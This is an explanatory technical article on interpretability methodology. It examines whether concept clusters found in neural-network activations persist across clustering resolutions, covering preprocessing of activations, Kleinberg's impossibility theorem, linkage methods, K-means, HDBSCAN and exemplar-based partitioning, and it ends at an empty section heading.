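# Testing whether concept clusters in neural networks are stable across clustering resolutions

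## Concept categories, resolution and two kinds of stability

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers at each layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, often sort these lists into groups of similar ones, look at the inputs behind each group, and read the group as a concept the network has learned, such as nouns, places in Germany, or pictures with stripes. The researcher chooses how finely to sort the lists, and changing this setting changes the groups, sometimes slightly and sometimes beyond recognition. A test of stability across resolutions repeats the sorting at several settings and checks which groups reappear. It is meant to distinguish groups that reflect the network from groups that reflect only the setting.

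An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) inside it. A vector with $n$ entries is a point in $n$-dimensional space, so two activations can lie close together or far apart. A *partition* divides a set of items into *clusters*, with each item in exactly one. The *centroid* of a cluster $C$ is the mean of its members,

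$$c = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} x,$$

and it usually stands in for the cluster when a researcher needs a single vector.

### From cluster to concept

The practice is much older than today's language models. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences such as "woman smash plate". He encoded each of the 29 words in the vocabulary as 31 bits, with a different single bit switched on for each word, so nothing in the input marked *cat* as more like *mouse* than like *break*. The network had 150 hidden units between input and output. At every step, it received a copy of their previous values along with the new word, to give it a memory.

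After six passes through about 27,000 words, Elman froze the network's connections, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden activations for every word in its context. He averaged the activations for each word and grouped the resulting 29 vectors by hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest items first, then joins the resulting groups until all the items are in one tree. Although the network had never been given category labels, the tree separated verbs from nouns. Within those branches, the nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animates into human and nonhuman, and the verbs according to whether they took a direct object.

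Elman also reported an objection to his method that he credited to Tony Plate. The hidden-unit activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow similar words. The activations for two nouns, averaged over all their contexts, could therefore be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all the individual activations, and no instance of a word fell in another word's branch. This shows that each word forms its own cluster, but it is weaker support for the noun and verb branches higher up.

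Elman also replaced *man* throughout the input with *zog*, a word the network had never seen, without any further training. The averaged activation for *zog* took the same place in the tree that *man* had held. Elman interpreted this as the network extending its knowledge of context to a new word. The result would also be expected under Plate's objection, because *zog* appeared in all the contexts where *man* had appeared.

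Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, reran the simulation with a slightly different input code and got less clear results. In a typical network, averaging by the current word separated nouns from verbs poorly, while averaging by the word to be predicted gave much better clusters. They then clustered the words without the network, using the probabilities of what followed each word in the text. The resulting tree looked very similar to the one from the network averaged by current word. Chater and Conkey took this to mean that the network had successfully sampled the statistics of its text, which seems right. But it also means that a cluster in the activations may have already been present in the data before training.

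Later researchers applied the method to larger models. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, took about 210,000 tokens of news text, extracted their activations from BERT, a twelve-layer language model, and built 1,000 clusters at each layer. They called a cluster a "concept candidate" until human annotators could name what its members had in common. The annotators judged 243 of 279 clusters from the final layer meaningful. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same clustering procedure but simply states that "each cluster represents a latent concept." Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, did much the same with image networks, grouping images that produce similar activations in a layer and interpreting the groups as concepts the layer has learned.

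### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now look for concepts with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

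The encoder turns an activation $x$ into $m$ numbers. The function $\sigma$ keeps all of them at zero or above, and most of them at exactly zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a direction of its own and adds up the results, so that

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,W^{\text{dec}}_i .$$

Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, has a direction $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$ on each input $x$. Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while penalising the use of many latents at once. The researcher chooses the dictionary size $m$.

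In this notation, a clustering would reconstruct $x$ from a single vector, the unscaled centroid of its cluster. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can cover all the combinations with six latents, two of which are active on a blue square. A clustering needs nine clusters to tell the combinations apart. With three, it can group by colour or by shape, but it loses the other property. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes the same distinction for her own clustering method, where lying near regions A and B does not make an activation the sum of A and B.

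### Settings that act as resolution

*Resolution* (or granularity) is how finely a method divides the data. In Elman's tree, it depends on where the tree is cut. A horizontal cut near the top gives two clusters, verbs and nouns, while a lower cut gives more clusters and separates humans from animals. The tree does not determine which height to use, so the researcher has to choose one. Other methods set resolution with different parameters.

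| Setting | Where it occurs | Change that gives finer groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters $K$ | K-means, which places $K$ centroids and assigns each point to the nearest | Larger $K$ |
| Cut height | Hierarchical clustering | Lower cut |
| Distance threshold | Rumbelow's method, in which an activation founds a new region if no existing one is near enough | Smaller threshold |
| Minimum cluster size | HDBSCAN, which Bäuerle and colleagues use; it looks for dense areas and leaves stray points out | Smaller minimum |
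| Dictionary size $m$ | SAEs | Larger dictionary |

Practical concerns often decide the number of clusters. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 because they wanted few clusters with more than 1,000 tokens and few with under five distinct words. They had tried two standard rules for choosing the number, Elbow and Silhouette, and found neither reliable. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses 400 clusters for a comparison method from the same family, and neither number is an estimate of how many concepts a model has.

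The researcher still has to choose a distance threshold, though this seems less arbitrary than choosing the number of regions, which then follows from the data. Rumbelow sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances between sampled activations. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small language model from Google, lowering the threshold from the 8th percentile to the 0.5th raised the number of regions from 226 to 18,674. She warns that using the same percentile on two layers or two models does not imply that the regions divide meaning equally finely.

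The range is as wide for SAEs. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and they call the choice of size subjective. One reason is feature splitting, in which a large dictionary has several narrower latents in place of one latent from a small dictionary.

### Recurrence, persistence and refinement

"Stable" can mean two things here. *Recurrence* means that a cluster reappears at the same resolution when the random seed, data sample, data order or training run changes. *Persistence* means that it survives, with nearly the same members, over a range of resolutions. *PyGenStability* (Arnaudon, Schindler and colleagues, 2023) presents software that looks for communities in graphs and measures the two separately. The software measures recurrence by repeating its search from many random starts at each resolution and averaging the distance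 between the resulting partitions. It measures persistence by comparing the best partitions from different resolutions. *Multiscale mobility patterns and the restriction of human movement* (2022) applies this approach to travel data and counts a partition as robust only if it does well on both measures.

Either can occur without the other, and two pictures from von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, help to show it:

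- **Recurs without persisting:** of three groups of points, two lie close together, so K-means with $K=2$ joins the same two on every large sample, and at $K=3$ the joint cluster is gone.
- **Persists without recurring:** four equal groups sit at the corners of a square, and a hierarchical tree joins the top two over a range of cut heights on one sample but joins the left two on the next.

The first example assumes that K-means finds its best solution each time, which real runs do not always do. Its result also depends on how persistence is measured. The joint cluster lasts for only one value of $K$, but it could last over a wide range of cut heights if the third group is far away. A claim of persistence therefore needs to specify the scale used.

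In the second example, if one side of the square represents colour and the other represents shape, each way of pairing corresponds to a real property. The failure to recur then shows only that two coarse clusters cannot capture both properties.

A *refinement* of a partition is a finer partition in which every cluster lies wholly inside one cluster of the coarser one. Of two cuts through the same tree, the finer always refines the coarser because the method built the tree by merging whole groups, so this nesting is not evidence about the network. Separate runs of K-means with different $K$ need not produce nested clusters, so if their clusters do nest, that is some evidence about the network.

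### Three readings of a cluster

Suppose a cluster of animal names turns up in a model's activations. The category may belong to the network, in which case the names would cluster together whatever the settings. It may instead be an artifact of the settings, because the method had to produce $K$ groups and happened to split a smooth cloud of points there. Or the network may have real structure at several scales. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT's animals fall into land, sea and flying ones, and on this view "animals" and "sea animals" are both real categories in the network.

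Statisticians have long argued over this question outside the context of neural networks. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, separates realist aims, where the researcher wants to discover a structure that exists independently of the researcher, from constructive aims, where the researcher splits the data for a practical purpose. He denies that any single clustering is the true one for all purposes. His example from biology fits the third reading well, because organisms fall into species, genera and families, and data may also form clusters at more than one level.

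The readings predict different behaviour when the resolution changes. If the category belongs to the network, its members should stay together over a wide range of settings. A much coarser partition should place the whole cluster inside a larger one, and a much finer partition should split it into subgroups of its own members. If the category is a product of the setting, a small change in $K$ should move its boundary and spread its members across new clusters that also include members of neighbouring ones, and no setting should stand out from the next. If there is structure at several scales, the partition should change little within several separate ranges of resolution and change quickly between them. Arnaudon and colleagues built a 270-node graph with this structure, planting partitions into 27, 9 and 3 groups, and their program recovered all three. This was an easy case because they knew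 the answer beforehand. The levels also need not nest, since the program's coarser partitions can cut across its finer ones.

One network may well contain clusters of all three kinds, so the question has to be asked of each cluster separately. Persistence can't show whether training produced a category, because a category already present in the statistics of the text, like those Chater and Conkey found without a network, would persist just as well. Readable names don't settle the question either. Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators whether a cluster would still form a meaningful group if merged with its sibling, the cluster next to it in the tree, and they said yes for 142 of 187 clusters. For example, percentages and sums of money were siblings that together made up decimal numbers. We would expect this result under the third reading, but also, to some degree, because people are good at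 naming things.

### Monitoring and editing by concept

When concept clusters are used to monitor a model, the clustering resolution determines what triggers the monitor. Moving a monitor from the cluster of money figures to the cluster one merge higher in the tree would make it fire on percentages too.

Rumbelow tested her regions as detectors for 500 concepts, and for each concept she chose the region that worked best on labelled examples. She scored them by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. With region means as detectors, the average was 0.889 at 226 regions, 0.937 at 5,796 and 0.930 at 18,674. When she instead used the activation that had founded each region, the score fell from 0.866 at 226 regions to 0.832 at 5,796. A finer dictionary has more candidate regions for each concept, so part of any gain may come from the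 wider choice.

Resolution matters more when clusters are used to edit a model, because the centroid determines what is removed. The comparison method in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, which uses 400 clusters, assigns an activation to a cluster, takes the centroid as the concept's vector, and deletes the activation's component along it. If two clusters are merged, the new centroid is the size-weighted average of the old ones. That direction may match neither concept and, as Rumbelow points out about means in general, need not resemble anything the model produces. If the clusters are real at both resolutions, the editor has to choose between a narrow edit and a broad one and can check the result against that choice. If the cluster is an artifact of the chosen $K$, a slightly different $K$ would have led the editor to remove a different direction,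 and a change in the model's behaviour after the edit would be poor evidence that the named concept had been removed.

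## Preparing activations and grouping them at several resolutions

The choice of activations and the distance between them affects the clusters at every resolution. If one large, uninformative dimension dominates the distance, the same misleading clusters may appear at $K=50$, $K=100$ and $K=200$ and look persistent. It is best to settle the preparation first and keep it fixed while varying the resolution.

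### Layers and tokens

The choice of layer affects which concepts can be found. Dalvi and colleagues found mostly shallow lexical groups in BERT's lower layers and more groups based on meaning in the higher ones. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) studied networks that take graphs as input. They clustered the last layer in which nodes exchange information with their neighbours, reasoning that later layers represent the nodes better. Either choice can be defended, but a comparison across resolutions has to stay within one layer, because layers also differ in the geometry of their activations.

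The choice of tokens matters just as much. Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 sentences, or about five million tokens, at random from a news corpus. They removed words that occurred only once, closed-class words such as prepositions, and tokens that occurred more than ten times, then clustered the remaining 210,000 or so. When BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' activations.

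Their cap on repeated tokens affects stability. If *said* occurs 5,000 times in similar sentences, its activations form a tight clump that few methods will split until the resolution is very fine. The clump will persist, but only because the text repeated one word. Repeats also pull K-means centroids towards common words, because every copy adds to the error that K-means minimises.

Dropping common words can leave clusters that match fewer known concepts, though. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) removed words that occurred fewer than 5 times or more than 1,000 times from the data for one layer of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. This halved the data, and the share of part-of-speech tags that at least one cluster matched fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. They take this as a reason to cluster all the data. Part of the fall may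 simply be because a tag such as "determiner" covers a few very common words, and no cluster can match the tag once those words are gone. A compromise would be to keep every word but limit how many occurrences of each enter the sample.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* includes the special token that BERT uses to classify a whole sentence and treats it as another word, so a cluster may contain words, sentence tokens or both. Because a cluster of sentence tokens groups sentences, its persistence across resolutions means something different from that of a cluster of nouns.

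Image networks raise a similar problem with position. Each unit in a convolutional layer produces a grid of values, one for each location in the image. Bäuerle and colleagues summarize each grid by its maximum or mean, because an animal is the same wherever it appears in the image. The maximum measures how strongly a feature appears anywhere, while the mean reflects how much of the image it fills, so the two can produce different clusters.

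### The common offset

In a language model, activations for unrelated words tend to point in much the same direction. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this with *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If activations pointed equally in all directions, random pairs would average 0. In GPT-2, pairs of random words averaged roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

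A large offset that all the activations share is enough to produce this. Take the vectors $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(-1,0)$, which are opposite and have a cosine of −1. Adding the offset $(0,10)$ to both gives

$$\cos\big((1,10),(-1,10)\big)=\frac{-1+100}{101}\approx 0.98.$$

The difference between the two vectors has not changed, but they are now nearly identical by cosine. Subtracting their mean, $(0,10)$, from each vector brings the cosine back to −1. This subtraction is called *centring*.

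More generally, suppose that two activations lie at distance $r$ from a common centre $m$, in directions perpendicular to $m$ and at an angle $\theta$ to each other. Their cosine is then

$$\frac{\|m\|^2+r^2\cos\theta}{\|m\|^2+r^2}.$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives realistic values for $r$ and $m$. It averages the activations for each token type, then divides the distance of these averages from their common centre by the centre's distance from the origin. The ratio is around 0.8 in GPT-2's early and middle layers and falls to 0.3 in the last layer. For a typical pair with $\cos\theta=0$, the formula gives 0.61 at the first ratio and 0.92 at the second. These estimates are rough because they use averages for whole token types, but they are close to what Ethayarajh measured.

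Newer models also have this offset. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports an average cosine above 0.85 between random activations at mid-depth in every model of five families, and 0.99 or more in some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 models. In four of the families, the average rises quickly after the input layers, stays high and drops sharply in the last two layers. GPT-2 had its highest value at the very end, so a researcher can't assume that the same layer is safe in every model.

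The average cosine also differs between models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) used 20 emotionally neutral sentences as a baseline and found an average cosine of 0.686 in a Llama-3.2 model, 0.845 in a Qwen2.5 model and 0.988 in a Gemma-3 model. Without centring, a rule that joins any two activations with a cosine above 0.9 would group nearly all the sentences together in the Gemma model and keep most of them apart in the Llama model. As we would expect from the two-vector example, none of the models in that comparison gave a negative cosine for opposite emotions.

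Ethayarajh corrected for the offset by subtracting the average cosine of random pairs from every measured similarity. This works for comparing averages between layers, but it doesn't help with clustering, because subtracting the same number from every similarity leaves their order unchanged. Centring the vectors themselves can change the order.

### A few dominant dimensions

The offset is often concentrated in very few dimensions. The cosine between two vectors is a sum with one term per dimension, $u_iv_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, so each dimension's contribution can be measured separately. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite*. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a language model with 768 dimensions, a single dimension accounted for about 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the leading dimension had an average value of 180, while the others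 averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

If a dimension is 180 for every token, centring removes the problem. A dimension that also varies widely is a bigger problem because it determines which pairs of tokens count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the leading dimension and checking how well the rest predicted the original similarities. In layer 11 of BERT, the remaining 767 dimensions explained under 5% of the variance. In GPT-2's last layer, the remaining dimensions explained 82% after one was deleted and 23% after three were. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance $\|u-v\|$.

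The leading dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, and their weight in the cosine similarity did not match their effect on the model's output. A researcher who clusters such activations could therefore find a cluster of early tokens that persists at every resolution but has little to do with any concept. The clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found in BERT may have the same problem, because the procedure they describe extracts activations and then clusters them by squared Euclidean distance, with no step in between. Their annotators found most of the clusters meaningful, so the distances carried real information, but a few dimensions may have determined some of the boundaries.

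Timkey and van Schijndel recommend *standardising*, which means subtracting each dimension's mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

After this step, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. But the step also gives a dimension that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, which may amplify noise, so it is worth inspecting the data before applying it.

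Only some models need this step. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations as large as 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance there. Models whose values grew gradually needed hundreds of directions to account for as much.

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes *massive activations* as values that are very large in absolute terms and rare among their neighbours. They often occur at the token that marks the start of the text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they would disappear if a model had a separate, protected channel for its answer. In models of 160 and 290 million parameters, they formed again inside that channel, in a fixed dimension and at the start token,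 which the paper presents as evidence that they serve some function. This need not contradict Timkey and van Schijndel, because a value can help a network run without distinguishing concepts. The obvious precaution when clustering is to leave out the start token, as Rumbelow does.

### Scaling and distance

Bäuerle and colleagues instead divide each unit's activations by their largest absolute value over the data. They do not shift the activations, because they take zero to mean that a feature is absent. Centring would not change their results, since they use Euclidean distance, and subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves all Euclidean distances the same. Centring only matters for cosine similarity or when vectors are rescaled to unit length. A weakness of their scaling is that one extreme value sets the scale for a whole unit. If the maximum were 8,000, ordinary values in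 that dimension would shrink to almost zero.

The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance is also smaller than it seems. For vectors of unit length,

$$\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v),$$

so both measures rank pairs in the same order. The real decision is whether to discard length. Rumbelow does, on the common assumption that a network stores features as directions. She computes a centre $\mu$ from a sample of activations by averaging their unit directions, rescaling that average to unit length and multiplying it by the mean projection of the raw activations onto it. Each activation $a$ then becomes

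$$\phi(a)=\frac{a-\mu}{\|a-\mu\|}.$$

Averaging directions instead of raw vectors should keep a few very large activations from determining the direction of the centre. Rumbelow acknowledges not having compared this approach with Euclidean distance or with other ways of centring.

For language models, a reasonable starting point is to drop the start token, centre the activations, standardise them if a few dimensions hold most of the variance, and rescale each vector to unit length. The researcher can then change one of these choices and repeat the whole analysis. A cluster that disappears when the data are standardised may depend on one or two dimensions, even if it persists as $K$ changes.

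### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Once the distances are fixed, one might hope that a good enough method would find the right number of groups on its own. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any rule that takes the distances between a finite set of points and returns a single partition. He asked for three properties:

- *Scale-invariance*: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
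- *Richness*: for every possible partition, some set of distances makes the rule return it.
- *Consistency*: shrinking distances inside clusters and stretching distances between clusters does not change the partition.

He proved that no rule has all three properties. Richness means that some distances $d_0$ make the rule put every point in its own cluster, and other distances $d_1$ make it return a different partition. Multiplying $d_1$ by a large enough number makes every distance in it exceed the corresponding distance in $d_0$. The rule still returns the partition for $d_1$, because it is scale-invariant. But every pair of points was in different clusters under $d_0$, so moving from $d_0$ to the enlarged $d_1$ only stretches distances between clusters. Consistency then requires the rule to keep every point in its own cluster, which contradicts the partition that scale-invariance requires.

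Kleinberg also showed that any two of the properties are compatible. He used single linkage, which keeps joining the two closest groups, and varied the stopping rule, which in effect sets the resolution. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates only richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates only scale-invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only consistency.

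The consistency condition is open to doubt. If a loose cluster shrinks into two tight groups, splitting it seems sensible, yet consistency forbids that. So although the theorem shows that any rule producing a single partition must violate at least one of its conditions, it doesn't show that clustering is hopeless. In practice, researchers often give up a condition by fixing a scale. Computing a series of partitions avoids committing to one scale, but the researcher must still judge which clusters to believe.

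### Agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering, the bottom-up merging that Elman used, produces such a series in one run. Stopping after $N-K$ of these merges, where $N$ is the number of points, leaves $K$ clusters. The methods differ in what "closest" means for clusters $A$ and $B$ with centroids $c_A$ and $c_B$:

| Linkage | Distance between $A$ and $B$ | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Smallest distance between a member of $A$ and a member of $B$ | Follows elongated shapes, but joins groups through thin chains of points |
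| Average | Mean distance over all such pairs | Less prone to chains, but small changes can reorder merges |
| Ward | $\frac{\lvert A\rvert\lvert B\rvert}{\lvert A\rvert+\lvert B\rvert}\lVert c_A-c_B\rVert^2$ | Compact clusters, with large ones slow to merge |

Ward's formula measures how much a merge would increase the total squared distance between members and their centroids. It suits researchers who plan to use the centroid as a concept's vector, since choosing the merge with the smallest increase keeps members close to their centroid.

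Single linkage has the best theoretical claim to stability. In *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, Carlsson and Mémoli (2010) changed Kleinberg's question by asking for a tree instead of a partition, and showed that single linkage is the only method that satisfies three conditions of their own. They also proved that its trees change only slightly when the data change slightly. In the simplest case, if no distance between two points changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no merge height changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

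This follows from how the heights arise. Two points $x$ and $y$ join at

$$h(x,y)=\min_{\text{chains from }x\text{ to }y}\;\max_{\text{steps}}\;d(x_i,x_{i+1}),$$

the longest step on the best chain of points between them. If every step changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so does this number.

Average linkage has no such guarantee. For example, if three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2.01, the left and middle points join at height 1, and the right one joins them at 1.51. If the middle point moves to 1.01, the middle and right points join first, at height 1, and the left one joins them at 1.51. Moving one point by 0.01 therefore raises the height at which the left and middle points join from 1 to 1.51, whereas under single linkage it rises only to 1.01. Similarly, in the square of four equal groups from the previous section, a small change decides which pair joins first.

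The same formula shows why few people use single linkage on activations. Suppose two dense groups are 10 units apart, with a row of stray points one unit apart between them. Single linkage joins the groups at height 1, because the stray points connect them in short steps. Large samples of text are likely to contain words that bridge two categories in this way, so a single linkage tree tends to have one giant cluster that picks up points one at a time. The guarantee still holds, since the tree barely changes between samples, but its clusters may be useless. Dalvi and colleagues rejected both single and average linkage as replacements for Ward on similar grounds, because each relies on assumptions about the shape of the space and the noise in it.

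### Nested trees and independent runs

As the previous section explained, cuts through a single tree are nested by construction. The same construction leaves most clusters unchanged from one cut to the next. Moving from 100 clusters to 101 splits one cluster and leaves the other 99 unchanged, and moving from 100 to 110 leaves at least 90 unchanged. This is true of any data, even random points with no cluster structure, so we can't learn anything about the network from the fact that many clusters stay unchanged between cuts.

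Recursive splitting has the same problem, though it works from large clusters down to small ones. It divides the data into a few clusters, then divides each of those separately. The method takes little compute and the result is easy to browse. However, a small cluster can't contain points from two large ones, because the method never compares points across an earlier boundary. If the first split puts some animal names in one cluster and some in another, later steps can't group them together again.

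K-means run separately at each $K$ allows nesting to fail. The method chooses $K$ starting centroids, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats until little changes. It aims for a small value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x\in C_k}\|x-c_k\|^2,$$

but can get stuck in a poor solution, so researchers usually restart it several times and keep the best. Since a run at $K=200$ has no access to the result at $K=100$, it can redraw every boundary, which is why nesting between separate runs counts for something. How much nesting to expect from unstructured data is a separate matter, since two sets of compact regions in the same space will partly line up anyway.

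The runs at different $K$ have to be independent. Starting the $K=200$ run from the 100 centroids already found would save time but favour the old boundaries. It is safer to draw new starting points at every $K$, and to run each $K$ more than once so that differences between random starts aren't mistaken for differences between resolutions. Doubling $K$ each time, for instance from 25 to 400, covers a wider range of resolutions in the same number of runs than raising it by one. A tree can still be used if the coarse cut comes from one sample of the data and the fine cut from another, with a shared set of activations assigned to the clusters of both.

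Magister and colleagues ran K-means with several values of $k$, the number of clusters. One of their test graphs had 300 ordinary nodes and 80 attached five-node structures shaped like houses, and the network had to tell whether a node was at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside one. They compared values of $k$ by how accurately a classifier could predict this position from a node's cluster alone, and accuracy was highest at $k=10$. At $k=5$, different concepts ended up in the same cluster. Comparing one score per value is a sensible way to choose a useful $k$, but it doesn't show which clusters persisted from $k=5$ to $k=10$ because it doesn't track their members.

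### Concept discovery in BERT, and its cost

Running a method many times is practical only if each run needs few computing resources, and the best-known method for finding concepts in BERT needs a lot of memory. Dalvi and colleagues used Ward linkage, which needs the distances between all pairs of points, so memory grows with the square of the number of points. For 200,000 activations, it takes about 400 GB. This is the main reason they discarded so much of their text. They chose 1,000 clusters by trial, and Hawasly and colleagues report that 600 to 1,000 had given a satisfactory balance between clusters that were too large and too small. This comparison of cluster sizes doesn't show which clusters keep the same members when the number of clusters changes.

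Dalvi and colleagues also varied how fine their labels were. They counted a cluster as matching a part-of-speech tag if at least 90% of its tokens carried the tag, and about 30% of the 1,000 clusters in the last layer matched one. When they merged the tags into nine broad ones, the figure rose to 50%. They read this as a sign that the model had learned coarser categories than the original tags. Some rise was inevitable, because a cluster that matches a narrow tag must also match the broad tag that contains it.

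Hawasly and colleagues compared Ward's method with two methods that need fewer computing resources, at $K=600$, the lower end of that range. One was K-means with 10 restarts, and the other made a single pass through the data, replaced nearby points with their average and then built a tree from the averages. They used models that they had trained further to tag words, so they could check the clusters against the tags. *Alignment* is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words belong to one tag, and *coverage* is the share of tags that at least one cluster matches. With 500 GB of memory available, they got these results for parts of speech in BERT:

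| Method | Words clustered | Alignment, layer 12 | Coverage, layer 12 | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| Single pass, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 9.0 hours | 14 GB |

K-means clustered almost four times as many words as Ward in less time and with about 3% of the memory. On the same 245,000 words, alignment was 60.2% for K-means and 47.8% for Ward, with equal coverage, so the gain in quality did not come only from the extra data. The median cluster size was 319 words for K-means and 275 for Ward, and Ward's sizes had a longer tail.

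This helps a stability test mainly because a researcher can run K-means dozens of times on data that Ward can barely cluster once. The comparison is weaker evidence about which method finds the network's own categories. Training a model to tag words pushes its activations towards those tags, so recovering them is a fairly easy test, and $K$ stayed at 600 throughout. The difference of 12 percentage points on identical data also shows that the method is itself a setting that affects the results, so a cluster that persists over many values of $K$ under K-means may be absent from a Ward tree.

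### HDBSCAN

K-means and Ward have to place every point, even one that belongs nowhere. HDBSCAN does not. For each point, it measures the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, called the *core distance*, which is small in dense areas and large in sparse ones. It then replaces the distance between two points with

$$\max\{\text{core}(x),\ \text{core}(y),\ d(x,y)\},$$

so that stray points end up far from everything. Next, it builds a single linkage tree on these new distances. This greatly reduces chaining, since the points that would form the thin bridge have large core distances. Finally, it ignores splits that only shed a few points, keeps the branches that last over the widest range of densities, and labels the remaining points as noise.

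Bäuerle and colleagues chose HDBSCAN because it needs few parameters, handles noise and gives some indication of how strong each pattern is. It also finds groups of uneven density, which a single distance threshold cannot do. But when activations have thousands of dimensions, distances between points become similar, which makes density hard to estimate, and the method may label most of the data as noise. To get a partition, the researcher has to either drop the noise points or give them their own cluster. The choice needs to be the same at every resolution, because the set of noise points changes with the settings.

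HDBSCAN selects clusters partly by how long their branches persist, but it measures persistence within one tree built from one sample, so selection is not an independent test of a cluster's stability. Changing only the minimum cluster size does not provide one either, because as long as $k$ is fixed, the tree stays the same and only the choice of branches changes.

### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow's method, Exemplar Partitioning, is designed for millions of activations. It is based on *leader clustering*, which goes through the data once and never needs all the pairwise distances. It works on the centred, unit-length vectors $\phi(a)$, with one minus the cosine as the distance:

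1. Take a sample of activations, compute the distances between pairs within each batch, and find the $p$-th percentile. The mean of these percentiles over the batches is the threshold $\theta_p$.
2. Read activations from a stream of text. If the nearest existing *exemplar* lies within $\theta_p$, the new activation joins its region.
3. If none is near enough, the activation becomes the exemplar of a new region and keeps that role for good.
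4. Stop when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, creates no new region.

Keeping the exemplars fixed solves a problem Rumbelow encountered with running means. A region's mean moves as the region grows, and this affects which activations join it next. Some regions drifted towards the centre of the data and absorbed most of the activations. However, the first activation in each region becomes its fixed exemplar, so shuffling the text gives somewhat different regions.

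With $p=1$, two activations count as near if they are closer than about 99% of the sampled pairs. Because the threshold is a percentile, multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change which pairs count as near, so the method is scale-invariant in Kleinberg's sense. On the layer of Gemma-2-2B-it described in the previous section, each halving of $p$ roughly tripled the number of regions.

The regions are built separately at each threshold, so the fine ones need not fit inside the coarse ones. Rumbelow tried this on 300 prompts that each contained a number, a colour in brackets and a second colour, such as "40 (blue) red". A coarse threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour. A finer threshold gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. The finer build could have grouped the prompts by the bracketed colour instead, so the nesting is a real finding, although the prompts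 had only two obvious properties to find.

Two details complicate a comparison between thresholds. The released dictionaries all use the same random seed, so the first activation in the stream is an exemplar in every build on a given layer, which makes the builds less independent than they could be. Shuffling the stream for each threshold would help. The stopping rule also means that finer dictionaries are built from more text. On the Gemma layer above, the build at $p=8$ stopped after about 295,000 activations and the one at $p=0.5$ after 11.9 million, or 40 times as many. A category that appears only in the fine dictionary may therefore be a finer distinction, or it may come from activations that the coarse build stopped too early to include. Running the coarse build for as long as the fine one would separate the two explanations. As Rumbelow notes, the rule does not guarantee that a build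 includes every kind of activation, and one that turns up once in 100,000 tokens could easily arrive after the build has ended.

### Equal settings and unequal fineness

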